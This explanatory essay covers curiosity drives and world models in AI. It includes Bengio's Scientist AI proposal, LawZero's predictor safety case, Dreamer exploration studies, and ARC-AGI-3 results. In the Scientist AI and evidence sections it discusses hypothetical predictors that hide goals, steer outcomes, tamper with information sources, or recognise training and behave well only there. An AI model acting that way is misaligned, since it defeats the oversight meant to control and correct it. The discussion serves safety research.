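No computer can average over every theory, so the inference machine is a neural network that learns to approximate that average. Bengio and colleagues plan to train it largely on examples that the world model generates. They compare this to Go, where the rules fit on a page but playing well takes a large network. AlphaGo surpassed human players by practising on games generated from those rules.

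Scientist AI also treats text differently from how a language model does. If its data contain the sentence "AI will never surpass humans", it records that somebody wrote it and separately estimates whether it is true. Bengio and colleagues worry that a model that learns to imitate human writers may also pick up human drives, such as self-preservation.

According to the Scientist AI proposal, an AI becomes a dangerous agent only if it combines intelligence, goals and affordances, which are ways of acting on the world. Scientist AI would be intelligent but have no goals, and it would only give probabilities. The proposal defines a goal as a preference for one outcome over another when everything else is equal. A chess program, for example, prefers winning to losing. A classifier that learns to give accurate probabilities has no such preference, but it acquires one if its designers give one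 answer twice the weight. An epistemic drive is also a goal in this sense, because a curious agent prefers whichever outcome teaches it more.

### Keeping goals out

A system that only answers questions can still affect the world through the people who act on its answers. Bengio and colleagues point out that if it tried to maximise its long-term accuracy, it might try to make the world more predictable. It would then resemble the AI that destroys a town to have fewer unanswered questions about it. To avoid this incentive, they would train the system on a fixed dataset and score it only on how well it accounts for that data, so that it could improve its score only by changing its own parameters.

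They also want every question to have exactly one correct probability, so that the system has no freedom to pick an answer that serves a goal. The system would keep no memory of earlier questions, which would make a long plan hard to carry out. If a forecast might affect the result, as it could in an election, users could ask what would happen if nobody saw the forecast.

A theory in the world model might contain a hidden agenda. Bengio and colleagues argue that even 10 extra bits of instructions would cut such a theory's weight by a factor of 1,024. However, this penalty matters only if the extra bits explain nothing. A theory of human behaviour has to describe people's goals in detail, and it gains weight by doing so. The design therefore depends on the system representing goals without adopting them.

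### LawZero's safety case

Bengio launched LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit, to develop Scientist AI. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* reports that it started in June 2025 with $40 million in philanthropic funding. LawZero (2025) announced a Gates Foundation grant that August. It has since received CAN$300 million from the governments of Canada and Germany, according to The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026).

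*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson et al.), published by LawZero in July 2026, gives a formal argument that AI built to understand the world without pursuing goals would be safe. In the proposed system, a Predictor gives probabilities, and separate code called the Scaffold selects the queries and which answers to release. Before releasing an answer, the Scaffold queries the Predictor for how much the release would raise the probability of a specified harm, and withholds the answer if the increase is too large.

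The central requirement is consequence-invariance. Training may teach the Predictor to forecast the consequences of its answers, but it must never favour one version of the Predictor over another because of those consequences. Bengio and colleagues make this precise by considering swaps of future events that leave the past and all prior probabilities unchanged. Such a swap should not change the answers of a Predictor that has no preference about the future.

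They illustrate this with a number that moves up or down by one at each step. The chance of moving up equals the probability the Predictor publishes, as long as that probability is between 25% and 75%. Every forecast in that range is therefore correct, so accuracy alone can't determine which one the Predictor gives.

A Predictor steering the number toward 5 could forecast a 75% chance of moving up whenever the number is below 5, and 25% whenever it is above. But up and down are interchangeable in this world, so a consequence-invariant Predictor must give the same chance of moving up at 3 as of moving down at −3. If it forecasts a 75% chance of moving up at 3, it must forecast 25% at −3. The Predictor steering toward 5 forecasts 75% at both, so it fails this test. One steering toward 0 forecasts 25% at 3 and 75% at −3, so it passes even though it is also steering the number. Bengio and colleagues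 acknowledge this gap and say the number of such symmetries limits how strong the protection is.

Self-fulfilling forecasts also complicate the aim of having one correct answer. Suppose a bank has a 5% chance of failing if the published forecast is 5%, but a 90% chance if the forecast is 90%, because customers will panic. Both forecasts would be correct once published. LawZero leaves the choice to the Scaffold, which has to follow explicit, audited criteria, such as preferring the forecast less likely to lead to harm. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) proposes a way to choose between such forecasts without any discretion.

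The main theorem limits the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor, meaning one that would raise the odds of the specified harm too much despite the Scaffold's checks:

chance of a dangerous Predictor ≤ *C* × *R*

*R* is the largest fraction of dangerous Predictors among untrained ones with similar scores, and *C* is the largest factor by which training can multiply that fraction. If *R* is one in a billion and *C* is 1,000, the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor is at most one in a million.

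Bengio and colleagues expect *R* to be tiny because serious harm would take many coordinated errors. In their example, a chatbot gradually harms 100 healthy users, which requires the Predictor to misjudge 100 risky messages to each user. If each misjudgement had an independent 1% chance, the chance of all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They offer this only as an illustration. The independence assumption is unrealistic because a neural network uses the same parameters to answer every question, so a single failure to recognise gradual manipulation could cause all 10,000 errors. Nobody can directly calculate *C* or *R* in practice.

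The theorem also doesn't cover Scaffolds that act as agents or people who misuse the Predictor. The paper sets out requirements for a system rather than describing a working one, and it gives no finished method for turning ordinary text into records of who said what.

Other researchers have begun to build on the idea. *AI Safety* (2026) proposes combining the Predictor with other, partly independent controls. *AI and World Models* (2026) proposes an "Engineer AI" that would design devices and prove them safe enough to use. Methods that don't rely on AI would check the proofs.

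### Who chooses the next experiment?

Under the 2025 plan, Scientist AI also suggests experiments, which people perform or simulate. Bengio and colleagues would train a network, the experiment generator, to suggest an experiment more often the more information it is likely to yield. To estimate the information gain, the system picks a possible experiment, samples a theory from its world model and generates a result that would follow if the theory were true. A second network learns from many such trials how informative different experiments are. When people run a real experiment, they add the result to the data and the cycle repeats.

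This brings back an intrinsic reward, since the generator's reward is based on expected information gain, the quantity that KL-KSA maximises. By itself, that reward would favour turning off the heating in the earlier example of the town in winter.

The generator is still less dangerous than KL-KSA. Its reward comes from imagined results, so changing the real world doesn't increase it. It proposes experiments without planning a long series of actions, so it has little reason to protect itself or gather resources. It also samples from many experiments instead of always choosing the most informative one.

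Sampling reduces the risk of a harmful suggestion but doesn't remove it. Suppose 1,000 harmless experiments would each yield half a bit of information, and one harmful experiment would yield a full bit. An agent that maximised information gain would choose the harmful one. A generator that sampled in proportion to information gain would suggest it about once in 500 times. Over 1,000 suggestions from the same list, the harmful experiment would have an 86% chance of coming up at least once.

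Bengio and colleagues would therefore have Scientist AI check proposed experiments for harm. This check may often conflict with the search for information, since an experiment is informative when its outcome is uncertain. If two theories are equally likely and only one predicts that a mixture will explode, mixing the chemicals would yield 1 bit of information and carry a 50% risk of an explosion. A cautious check would reject the experiment, and the scientists would have to look for a safer way to decide between the theories.

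They also foresee that an AI designing experiments might plan to tamper with its source of information. They propose excluding tampering from the experiments it may consider, and having it treat its own computations as outside the world it is reasoning about. It would then have no reason to plan changes to its own code. The designers would still have to recognise other kinds of tampering, such as interfering with a laboratory instrument.

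In the 2026 safety case, Bengio and colleagues consider the objection that a competitive AI must be an agent because it has to run experiments, ask questions and use tools. They reply that the Predictor doesn't have to act itself, because people or the Scaffold can gather information using rules that others can inspect. Observations of the effects of the Predictor's answers can enter its training data only in a later training run. If a learned component chooses which tools to use, its success should depend only on how much it improves the Predictor's answers.

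This answer may keep a drive out of the Predictor, but it gives one to another component, because a component whose success depends on better predictions has an intrinsic reward. Bengio and colleagues accept that the system as a whole may be an agent even if the Predictor is not. Whether the system has an epistemic drive therefore depends on how it chooses experiments.

| How the system chooses experiments | Where an epistemic drive could arise |
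|---|---|
| Scientists think of experiments and ask the Predictor about the likely results | Only in the scientists |
| A generator suggests informative experiments, and scientists decide which to run | In the generator, though it cannot act on its suggestions |
| The Scaffold picks the most informative experiment and runs it automatically | In the system as a whole |
| The Predictor trains on rewards for what its own experiments reveal | In the Predictor itself |

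LawZero's requirements rule out rewarding the Predictor for its own experiments. They don't rule out a Scaffold that runs experiments automatically, although the safety theorem doesn't cover one. A laboratory might want such a Scaffold because waiting for people to approve every experiment takes time. The 2025 paper also warns that a user could turn Scientist AI into an agent by repeatedly asking it what an agent would do to reach some goal and then carrying out the answer.

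Byrnes's reply to Hawkins also applies to Scientist AI, since people will want to connect it to something that acts. Unlike Hawkins, Bengio and colleagues have a plan for the part that acts. They would put its goals in code that people can read rather than in a network's parameters.

Scientist AI would also have to search for good theories, which Bengio and colleagues compare to looking for all the world's mountains with poor eyesight and an altimeter. They suggest giving it every theory that human scientists have proposed. This partly avoids Byrnes's argument that an AI starting from nothing needs a curiosity drive, because curious humans would already have produced much of its data and many of its theories.

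### Evidence that a system has no goals

Good answers would be weak evidence that a Predictor had no goals, because a Predictor with a hidden goal could also answer well until a false answer served that goal.

The training record would provide better evidence. If researchers could use it to verify that no reward, update or choice between versions ever depended on the effects of the Predictor's answers, they could rule out one important source of goals. But a network can learn things that nobody rewarded directly, so they would also need to examine the trained network.

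One way to test whether a Predictor is steering towards an outcome is to look for broken symmetries. Researchers could ask it about two future outcomes that the evidence supports equally and see whether it consistently favours one. Bengio and colleagues doubt that this would work as a general test, because symmetries that affect the events of interest are hard to find. A Predictor might also fail the test because of an ordinary error, or pass it while steering towards an outcome that the symmetry leaves unchanged, like the number 0 in their example.

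They also suggest training many Predictors from different random starting points, grouping them by score, and searching each group for dangerous ones. Finding many would show that *R* is not small, but finding none would be weaker evidence that it is small, since the search might have missed them.

Tests of behaviour are also less convincing if a model can tell when it is in training. Researchers at LawZero disturbed the internal activity of language models with 8 to 32 billion parameters while the models processed one sentence, then asked them to identify the sentence. The models often did so with perfect accuracy. One of the disturbances, called dropout, is also a training technique, so a model might be able to use it to recognise training. Detecting a disturbance doesn't show that these ordinary language models had goals, but a model with a hidden goal could use the same ability to behave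 well only in training.

A test for an epistemic drive would have to give the Predictor a chance to bring about new observations. Researchers could ask it how likely each of several hundred telescope designs is to work if built. They would tell it in half of the questions that a high answer will get the telescope built, and in the other half that the decision is already final. This information doesn't affect whether a design works, so the average answer should be the same in both halves. If answers were consistently higher when they could get a telescope built, and the same test with bridge designs showed no such difference, the Predictor would appear to favour outcomes that produce information.

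Matching answers would be evidence against such a drive, but weaker evidence if the Predictor could recognise the test. They would not show whether the Scaffold seeks information for its own sake. To find that out, researchers would have to read its code and check whether it keeps running experiments whose results nobody can use.

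## Whether curiosity builds better world models

The Predictor that LawZero proposes would train on a fixed dataset, so it could learn only what the dataset covers. An agent that acts can choose which data to collect. If curiosity leads it to better data, it should learn a better world model, and several recent studies test this. A world model can be better because its predictions are more accurate or because it is more useful for the agent's tasks. These don't always go together, since an agent that predicts the shapes of clouds very accurately may still be unable to cook.

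### Learning a model while exploring

Many of these studies use Dreamer, a reinforcement learning agent that learns a world model from its past experience and then practises in situations the model predicts. In *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), Danijar Hafner and colleagues report that the third version, DreamerV3, did well on more than 150 tasks with the same settings. It was also the first algorithm to collect diamonds in the video game Minecraft from scratch.

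Dreamer summarises what it has observed in a latent state, a list of numbers with two parts. One part, *h*, is a memory of earlier states and actions. The other, *z*, adds what the current image *x* shows. At every step the model estimates *z* twice, first from memory alone and then again with the help of the image. In simplified form, training reduces

−log *p*(*x* | *h*, *z*) + KL( *q*(*z* | *h*, *x*) ‖ *p*(*z* | *h*) )

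The first term is small if the latent state holds enough detail to reconstruct the image, and the second is small if the model could have predicted *z* before receiving the image. Once its predictions from memory are good enough, the model can run without images. It predicts a state, the policy picks an action, the model predicts the next state, and so on. Researchers call this imagination. *MuDreamer* (2024) explains that Dreamer's policy learns purely from these sequences.

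Plan2Explore adds a curiosity drive to this kind of agent. Sekar, Rybkin and colleagues (2020), in *Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models*, wanted to avoid a weakness of earlier methods, which calculated how novel an observation was only after the agent had reached it. Their agent uses its world model to look for novelty in advance. Keller, Kutscher and colleagues (2026), in *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation*, combine the method with DreamerV3, and their agent repeats the following steps:

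1. The agent explores the real environment and stores its observations and actions.
2. The world model trains on sequences from this stored experience.
3. Five small networks, each with a different sample of the same experience, learn to predict the next latent state from the current one and the action.
4. Starting from stored states, the exploring policy imagines 15 steps ahead. Its reward at each step is the variance of the five networks' predictions.
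5. The policy trains on the imagined sequences to collect more of this reward. Another network estimates how much reward would follow after the fifteenth step.
6. The agent returns to the real environment with the improved policy and collects new experience.

Suppose one number in the latent state represents whether a door is open. The five networks predict that this number will be 0.9, 0.8, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 after the agent turns the handle, so their variance is 0.1. The policy learns in imagination to walk to the door and turn the handle, and the agent then does so in reality. If the door opens every time, all five predictions soon approach 1, the variance falls almost to zero and the agent goes elsewhere.

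Keller and colleagues use the intrinsic reward to train only the exploring policy, so the drive can shape the world model only through the data the agent gathers. Two agents with different drives therefore train their world models by the same method but on different data.

Sekar and colleagues tested whether the resulting models were useful. Their agent explored simulated control environments from images, without being given a task. It then adapted to several tasks with little or no practice and almost matched an agent that had access to the task rewards from the start.

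### Twenty-four drives in the same agent

Keller and colleagues compared 24 intrinsic rewards in DreamerV3. Nine, which they call the curiosity family, reward prediction error, uncertainty or learning progress. Four, the entropy family, reward the agent for visiting parts of the environment where it has little experience. The other eleven reward competency, the ability to bring about distinguishable outcomes. For example, an agent might learn a set of skills that a second network can tell apart from the agent's behavior.

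The experiments also varied how the model learns to represent observations. Standard DreamerV3 reconstructs each observation from the latent state. One variant, NE-Dreamer, instead predicts a compressed code for the next observation, and another, R2-Dreamer, aligns the latent state with a compressed code for the current observation.

The agents explored simulated bodies, a kitchen with a robot arm, and Craftax Classic, a game in which the player gathers resources and makes tools. Some achievements in Craftax depend on others. For example, an agent can't make a stone pickaxe until it has found the materials. The agents explored for 1 million steps with the bodies and the arm, and for 5 million in Craftax.

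Keller and colleagues then tested what they call zero-shot control. They trained a policy for a task entirely in the world model's imagination and ran it in the real environment without further practice. The agent still needed a way to predict the task reward. A separate network had learned to do this from whatever rewards the agent received while exploring, but this network could not affect the world model or the exploring policy.

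When agents controlled simulated bodies and sensed the bodies' joints, many matched a reference agent trained on the task reward. In Craftax, the best agent reached only 51% of the reference score. The curiosity family of rewards did best in both settings. Many of the entropy and competency rewards beat random exploration with the simulated bodies but brought no benefit in Craftax.

Keller and colleagues suspect that the structure of the game, Craftax, explains the drop. Craftax requires long plans and a memory of what the agent has done, whereas moving a body depends on physics that the model can learn from almost any movement. Learning from images doesn't seem to be the cause, because agents that controlled a two-legged walker from images still did well.

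The walker experiments also tested whether one model could serve several tasks. They compared agents that explored freely with an agent trained to stand, then used each agent's model to learn standing, walking and running in imagination. When the walker sensed its joints, the best models from free exploration were as useful, or nearly as useful, as those of agents trained on the task. When it used images, the competency rewards did much worse than the other rewards.

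The kitchen results were more mixed. An agent with random network distillation (RND), which rewards unfamiliar observations, learned to operate the microwave every time. Agents never succeeded with the hinged cabinet under any intrinsic reward, and they succeeded with the bottom burner under only one, in 20% of attempts. Rewarding exploration evidently doesn't ensure that an agent learns everything it could do in the kitchen.

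The overall ranking also needs some care, because it averages only the best four rewards in each family, chosen from the same results. On a scale where 0 is the worst rank among the 24 rewards and 100 is the best, curiosity averaged 83, entropy 65 and competency 53. The four curiosity rewards were chosen from nine, while entropy had only four, so its average includes its weakest. Competency had eleven and still came last, so its low rank is harder to dismiss.

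### The value of a head start

In another test, Keller and colleagues let the agents practise the task. They kept each agent's world model and stored experience but replaced everything it had learned specifically for the task. They trained a new policy briefly in imagination and then in the real environment, where the world model also continued to learn.

The best result in Craftax came from standard DreamerV3 with the Never Give Up reward. After 500,000 steps of practice, this agent scored 15.8, compared with 5.9 for one that started from scratch. The agent that started from scratch needed about 3.1 million steps, 6.2 times as many, to reach 15.8.

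These figures leave out the 5 million steps of exploration. Counting those, the curious agent took 5.5 million steps to reach a score that the other agent reached in 3.1 million, so curiosity was slower for this task alone. If the same exploration saved as many steps on a second task, the curious agent would need slightly fewer steps in total, 6.0 million compared with 6.2 million, but Keller and colleagues didn't test several tasks in Craftax. The estimate of the saving is also rough, because it comes from a smoothed learning curve and a slightly different method of evaluation.

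The comparison with an agent that starts from scratch also doesn't separate the effect of curiosity from the effect of having seen more of the game. The comparison between drives is better evidence of curiosity's effect, because every agent explored for the same number of steps and Never Give Up still came first.

Never Give Up sets the agent's reward by multiplying two kinds of novelty. Episodic novelty is high when a state differs from others the agent has recently visited. Lifelong novelty, which RND measures, is high when a state differs from those in all the agent's experience. Suppose an agent enters a cave it has rarely seen, where lifelong novelty is 4 and episodic novelty is 1, so its reward is 4. If it stands still, episodic novelty might fall to 0.1 within a few steps, which would cut the reward to 0.4 even though the cave is still rare in the agent's overall experience. The reward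 therefore encourages the agent to seek out rare places and to keep moving once it reaches them.

Keller and colleagues suggest that this reward works well in Craftax because it supplies a memory that the world model lacks. That explanation is plausible but uncertain, because the episodic part of their reward compares an imagined state only with earlier states in the same imagined sequence. The sequence is at most 15 steps long, which is a very short memory for a game that requires long plans.

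### Simple rewards and too much imagination

More elaborate rewards often did no better than simple ones. Keller and colleagues averaged the benefit of exploration over nine combinations of environment, senses and model. They measured the benefit as the difference in score, after equal practice, between an agent that had explored and one that started from scratch, as a percentage of the score of an agent fully trained on the task.

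| Intrinsic reward | How it works | Average benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Vanilla Curiosity | Prediction error in the model's own latent state | 17.7% |
| ICM | Prediction error in specially learned features | 12.8% |
| C-TeC | Distance between an action and a later state in learned features | 0.8% |
| Disagreement | Variance among five predictions, as in Plan2Explore | 19.8% |
| MAX | Disagreement among predicted probability distributions | 18.0% |
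| CIG | Disagreement, less what earlier steps already account for | 10.7% |
| RND | Unfamiliarity over the agent's lifetime | 20.1% |
| Never Give Up | RND multiplied by episodic novelty | 23.8% |
| APT-style | Distance from the most similar earlier states | −1.7% |
| Proto-RL | The same idea with better-trained features | 25.8% |

Pathak and colleagues used ICM, a feature-based reward, in VizDoom. Its extra features helped a lot there because the alternative was to predict raw pixels. They may help less in Dreamer, whose latent state has already discarded much of the irrelevant detail.

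The result for CIG seems to conflict with Joseph and colleagues' finding that CIG explored better than Plan2Explore. But Keller and colleagues changed parts of the method to fit their agent, and they measured how well agents learned a task afterwards rather than how much they explored. Similar changes affect other rows, so the table can't show that complexity itself is harmful. Curiosity may be the strongest family overall, but it didn't supply the best reward for every purpose, and Proto-RL, from the entropy family, has the highest average.

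Keller and colleagues also varied how long the task policy trained in imagination before it practised in the real environment. With the walker, longer training in imagination improved both the policy's first attempts and its later learning. In Craftax, going from 5,000 to 50,000 updates improved the policy's first attempts but made it learn less from practice. At 500,000 updates, the first attempts improved no further and later learning was much worse.

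Their explanation is that the model can simulate familiar parts of the game accurately while misrepresenting what the agent would need to do next. A policy that trains for a long time in such a model settles into what works there. For example, it might get very good at gathering wood but rarely try the steps that lead to better tools. The amount of imagined training may not be the only cause, because the 500,000-update policies had also trained alongside the world model during exploration, while the others started fresh with a finished model.

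### Knowledge, novelty and control

Success at a task is indirect evidence that a world model is accurate, but in a small environment researchers can compare the model with the truth. Gruaz, Modirshanechi and colleagues (2025) did this in *Merits of Curiosity*, using environments of 100 states arranged as rooms and corridors. Their agents counted how often each action led to each state and planned with the resulting probabilities. This let them learn efficiently and forget nothing, so any poor results probably came from the reward.

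The study compared six intrinsic rewards against three goals of exploration: finding every state, learning accurate transition probabilities, and visiting all states equally often. Visiting states equally often matters if the environment might change, because an agent that neglects a room won't notice when something valuable appears there.

In one set of tests, each environment had four special rooms. One was a sink, easy to enter and hard to leave, and another was a source with shortcuts to everywhere else. In the third, moves had partly random results, and the fourth was ordinary. The agents' rewards led them to different places:

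| Reward | What earns it | Where the agent spent its time |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | States it has rarely visited | Spread almost evenly |
| Surprise | Transitions its model considers improbable | Increasingly in the random room |
| Information gain | Transitions that change its model | Widely at first, then wherever random moves took it |
| Empowerment | States where its actions have many predictable results | Mostly in places it already knew, usually the sink |
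| Maximum occupancy | Improbable transitions and varied actions | Much as for surprise |
| Successor–predecessor exploration | Rare states and states that are hard to reach from elsewhere | Much as for novelty, but slower to even out |

Across another 135 kinds of environment, information gain was the best reward on average for finding every state and for learning an accurate model. Novelty was best for visiting states equally often. There were exceptions, such as environments where many actions led to a sink. Agents that sought information gain kept falling into the sink because their reward favored trying every action, and novelty seekers found new states faster. A reward made of three parts information gain and one part novelty was almost always close to the best for all three goals.

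The accurate models were also useful. Gruaz and colleagues added a task reward after 2,000 steps and told the agents where it was. The agents that had sought information gain reached it fastest because they could plan a route with the models they had learned. When the researchers added the reward without telling the agents, novelty seekers found it first. The best drive therefore depends on whether the agent will later know where the reward is.

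Empowerment did badly on all three goals, for a reason that its definition makes clear. It is the largest amount of information an agent's action *A* can carry about the next state *S*′:

empowerment = max over action probabilities of *I*(*A*; *S*′)

On an open floor, an agent whose four moves lead to four different squares has 2 bits of empowerment. In a corner, two of the moves leave it where it is, so only three results are possible and its empowerment falls to 1.58 bits. On a patch of ice where every move leads to a random neighbouring square, its choice of move doesn't affect where it ends up, so its empowerment is 0.

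An agent that seeks empowerment treats an unexplored square like ice. Before it has any data, it expects each move to lead anywhere with equal probability, so it calculates an empowerment of 0 and stays away. Gruaz and colleagues confirmed this by giving the agent the true transition probabilities. It then spent most of its time in the source room, which offered the most options. Empowerment can lead an agent with a good world model to places where it has control, but it gives an agent little reason to build that model.

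### Ice and lava

Mantiuk, Zhou and Wu (2025), in *From Curiosity to Competence*, added danger by using a grid with ordinary floor, ice on which moves had random results, and lava that ended the attempt. One agent used a table of counts like those in the six-reward study. With information gain as its reward, it explored the most thoroughly in 10,000 steps but often slipped from the ice into the lava. With empowerment as its reward, it never left its starting place and never died. With the sum of the two rewards, it explored most of the grid and avoided the ice once it had recognised it, which gave a better ratio of discoveries to deaths.

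Mantiuk and colleagues interpret the attraction to ice as a failure to separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty. But the agent with the table may have been drawn to ice partly because it was still learning there. After one successful move across ordinary floor, it is almost certain what the same move will do next time, but it needs many slips to estimate the probabilities on ice, just as flipping the coin of unknown bias still gave a little information after 100 flips.

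Mantiuk and colleagues also tested Dreamer, where the attraction to randomness has a different cause. They measured information gain by how much the latent state *z* changed once the model had the image, which is the second term in Dreamer's training loss. If the image shows a fair coin, the model gives even odds before each flip and is certain of the result afterwards, so the measure equals surprise and the noisy-TV problem returns. Their result is therefore stronger evidence against this approximation than against information gain itself.

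In environments with randomly moving walls, the Dreamer agent with this reward kept watching the walls and rarely reached the goal. When rewarded for novelty instead, the agent counted how often each latent state had occurred. But the world model kept changing a few details of those states as it learned, so the agent could collect reward while repeating a small range of actions. Both rewards depended on a model that was still changing, a problem an agent with a fixed table of states doesn't have.

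Mantiuk and colleagues let Dreamer explore without a task and then tested it on new layouts with only a task reward. Agents that had explored predictable environments did better if they had sought novelty or information gain, while empowerment was more useful after exploring random ones. In predictable environments, empowerment kept the agent in open areas away from walls and lava, but in random ones the agent had to keep moving to stay in control. Combining empowerment and information gain generally did at least as well as either alone, although the advantage was smaller than for the tabular agent.

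### Learning to see, and learning when to give up

Curiosity can also improve an agent's vision. In *Learning to See through Action*, Zarifis, Filntisis and colleagues (2026) trained simulated robot arms to collect images for a network that compresses and reconstructs them. One agent earned reward for images the network reconstructed badly. A second earned that reward plus another when its world model predicted the result of a movement worse than usual for that situation. After 10 million steps, the second agent's network reconstructed 3,000 new images with 14.5% less error than the first agent's. Random movement led to an error 26% higher than the first agent's.

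When Zarifis and colleagues added objects to the scene, the arm with both rewards pushed them further, and its network reconstructed them with 17% less error. An object that moves shows more of its sides, which plausibly explains the improvement. The researchers haven't yet tested whether the better images help a robot carry out a task.

A study of zebrafish suggests that animals may use their world models differently from most curious agents. Hadi, in *Intrinsic Goals for Autonomous Agents (Reece Keller)*, describes an experiment in which a larval fish watches a moving scene with its head held still. If its tail movements stop affecting the scene, the fish struggles, gives up for a while, and then tries again. Simulated fish with standard rewards, including prediction error, disagreement and learning progress, didn't alternate like this; some swam at full power throughout and others became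 passive.

Keller's alternative, 3M-Progress, gives the simulated fish a fixed model of how water normally behaves. The fish compares its new experience with this model and earns reward when the mismatch rises above or falls below its recent average. This reproduced the switching between effort and rest. The simulated fish also matched the real fish's brain activity about as well as another fish's brain did, although Keller had not trained it on brain data. The brain evidence is less specific than the behavioural evidence because, as Hadi points out, two patterns account for nearly all the activity. An ordinary prediction-error agent could predict about 60% of it while behaving quite unlike a fish.

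### What a capable agent must have learned

These experiments all test what sort of world model a drive produces. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) start instead from what an agent can do. They prove that if an agent can achieve many different goals, its choices must contain an approximate model of its environment, even if its designers never gave it one.

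The theorem covers environments with a finite number of states, all of which the agent can observe and reach from any other state. The transition probabilities must stay fixed. The agent's goals are sequences of up to *n* sub-goals, such as reaching one place and then another, or a choice between such sequences. Its failure rate *δ* means that it achieves every goal with at least 1 − *δ* times the highest possible probability. If *P* is the true probability that an action leads from one state to another, someone who can observe the agent's choices can estimate *P* with

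error ≤ √( 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − *δ*)) )

If an agent has a failure rate of 10% and can handle sequences of 101 sub-goals, the error for a transition with a probability of 0.3 is at most 0.07. For sequences of 10,001 sub-goals, it is at most 0.007.

In the proof, we offer the agent bets. Suppose a worn key opens a lock 30% of the time, but only the agent has any experience of it. Before trying the key 100 times, the agent must press a left button to bet on at most *k* successes or a right button to bet on more than *k*. An agent that chooses well will press the right button for every *k* up to 29 and the left button from 30 onwards. From where it switches, we can infer that the key works about 30% of the time, without looking inside the agent or watching it use the key.

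Agents that care only about the immediate result of an action are an exception. Richens and colleagues prove that such an agent can be optimal even though its choices reveal nothing about the transition probabilities. To choose between two keys for a single attempt, it only has to know which key is more likely to work. The theorem also allows an agent with limited goals to be ignorant of rare events, since a small absolute error can still be many times a rare event's probability.

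Richens and colleagues tested the method in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. As agents learned to handle longer goals, the models recovered from their choices became more accurate. This happened even though every agent violated the theorem's assumptions by failing completely at some goals.

Later work relaxes those assumptions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that choose partly at random, provided their failure rate is below one half. Such agents can't avoid learning about their environment by randomising, but the model that can be recovered from them is less accurate. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) assumes only that an agent performs well on average over a set of tests, so it may fail some badly.

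Nayebi also shows that an agent that can't observe everything needs a memory. Suppose an agent watches someone put a coin into one of two drawers, and sees well enough to identify the right drawer 90% of the time. It must bet on the coin's location later, when both drawers are shut and look the same. If its memory is the same whichever drawer it saw the coin go into, it has to bet the same way in both cases and will win half its bets on average. An agent that remembers what it saw can win 90%. Winning well over half the bets is therefore evidence that the agent's memory distinguishes the two cases.

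Simple bets reveal less about an agent's beliefs when part of the environment is hidden. An agent that thinks there is a 60% chance a coin is in the left drawer will make the same bet as one that thinks the chance is 90%. Nayebi solves this by offering a choice between the bet and a lottery with known odds, then repeating the choice with different odds. If the lottery has a 70% chance of winning, the first agent prefers the lottery and the second keeps the bet. Nayebi stresses that these results depend on the tests. If no goal depends on which drawer holds the coin, the agent doesn't need to remember where it is.

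### Competence without curiosity

Keller and colleagues cite the theorems of Richens and Nayebi to support their view that world models are central to intelligence. They also propose that the main function of intrinsic motivation is to build such models. The theorems support the claim about world models but don't address the one about motivation, because they apply to agents that already perform well, regardless of how they learned. In the experiment by Richens and colleagues, agents acquired accurate world models from data generated by a random policy, without any reward for seeking information.

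Random action was enough because the environment had only 20 states. In Craftax, an agent that acts at random rarely completes the chain of steps that leads to a better tool, so it collects little data about what happens afterward. The theorems imply that a generally competent agent in Craftax must have learned about those later steps. Curiosity and records of human players are two ways to get that data.

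A world model also does not guarantee competence. The theorems show that good performance implies knowledge of the environment, but an agent could predict its environment accurately and still plan badly. An accurate model does not show that a capable agent ever sought knowledge, either. A perfect copy of a capable agent would make the same choices as the original, so an observer could recover the same world model from it, even though the copy had never explored anything.

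## Whether language models seek information

A language model can gain a great deal of knowledge without exploring. In the first stage of training, it predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in text that people wrote, and the training algorithm adjusts its parameters to make the real next token less surprising. Surprise also serves as a reward for curious agents, which act to find more of it. But a language model's designers choose its training text, so an epistemic drive would not change the data it receives at this stage.

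Language models train on text that records what people learned by exploring, which fits Gwern's argument that shared experience can replace curiosity in each machine. The text also records how people find things out. A model trained on thousands of bug reports and laboratory notes can learn to change one thing at a time and compare the results, even if it was never rewarded for curiosity.

Text is less help with a new game whose buttons nobody has described, or with a long task that depends on what the agent itself found out an hour ago. It also can't supply the result of an experiment nobody has run, such as a strength test on a new alloy. Mathematics is a partial exception, because a proof that no earlier text contains can be found by reasoning, without new observations. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that Levent Alpöge produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis while working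 with Anthropic's model Claude.

In such cases an agent has to seek information, though it may do so only to win the game or build a bridge from the alloy.

### Games without instructions

*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) introduced a set of games that test whether an agent can learn how an unfamiliar environment works. According to *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues), the agent receives a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells and a list of legal actions, but no rules or goal. It has to work out what the cells represent, what its actions do and what counts as winning. A score of 100% means that the agent completed every level in no more actions than a typical person new to the game.

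Language models were very bad at this until recently. The best scored 0.51% when the games came out in March 2026. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 replays along with the models' reasoning, and found that models abandoned correct hypotheses and kept wrong ones. In one common failure, which it called "True Local Effect, False World Model", a model could be right about what an action did nearby but wrong about the game as a whole.

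On ARC Prize's list of results, scores then rose to 7.78% for GPT-5.6 in July, 99.95% for GPT-6 in September and 100% for GPT-6.2 in November. But these scores depend heavily on the harness, the software that passes observations to the model and carries out its actions. ARC Prize's standard harness lets a model keep only the notes it chooses to write. Another harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. The table combines the standard scores that ARC Prize and Faisal report with the highest scores on the list.

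| Model | Standard harness | Highest listed score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

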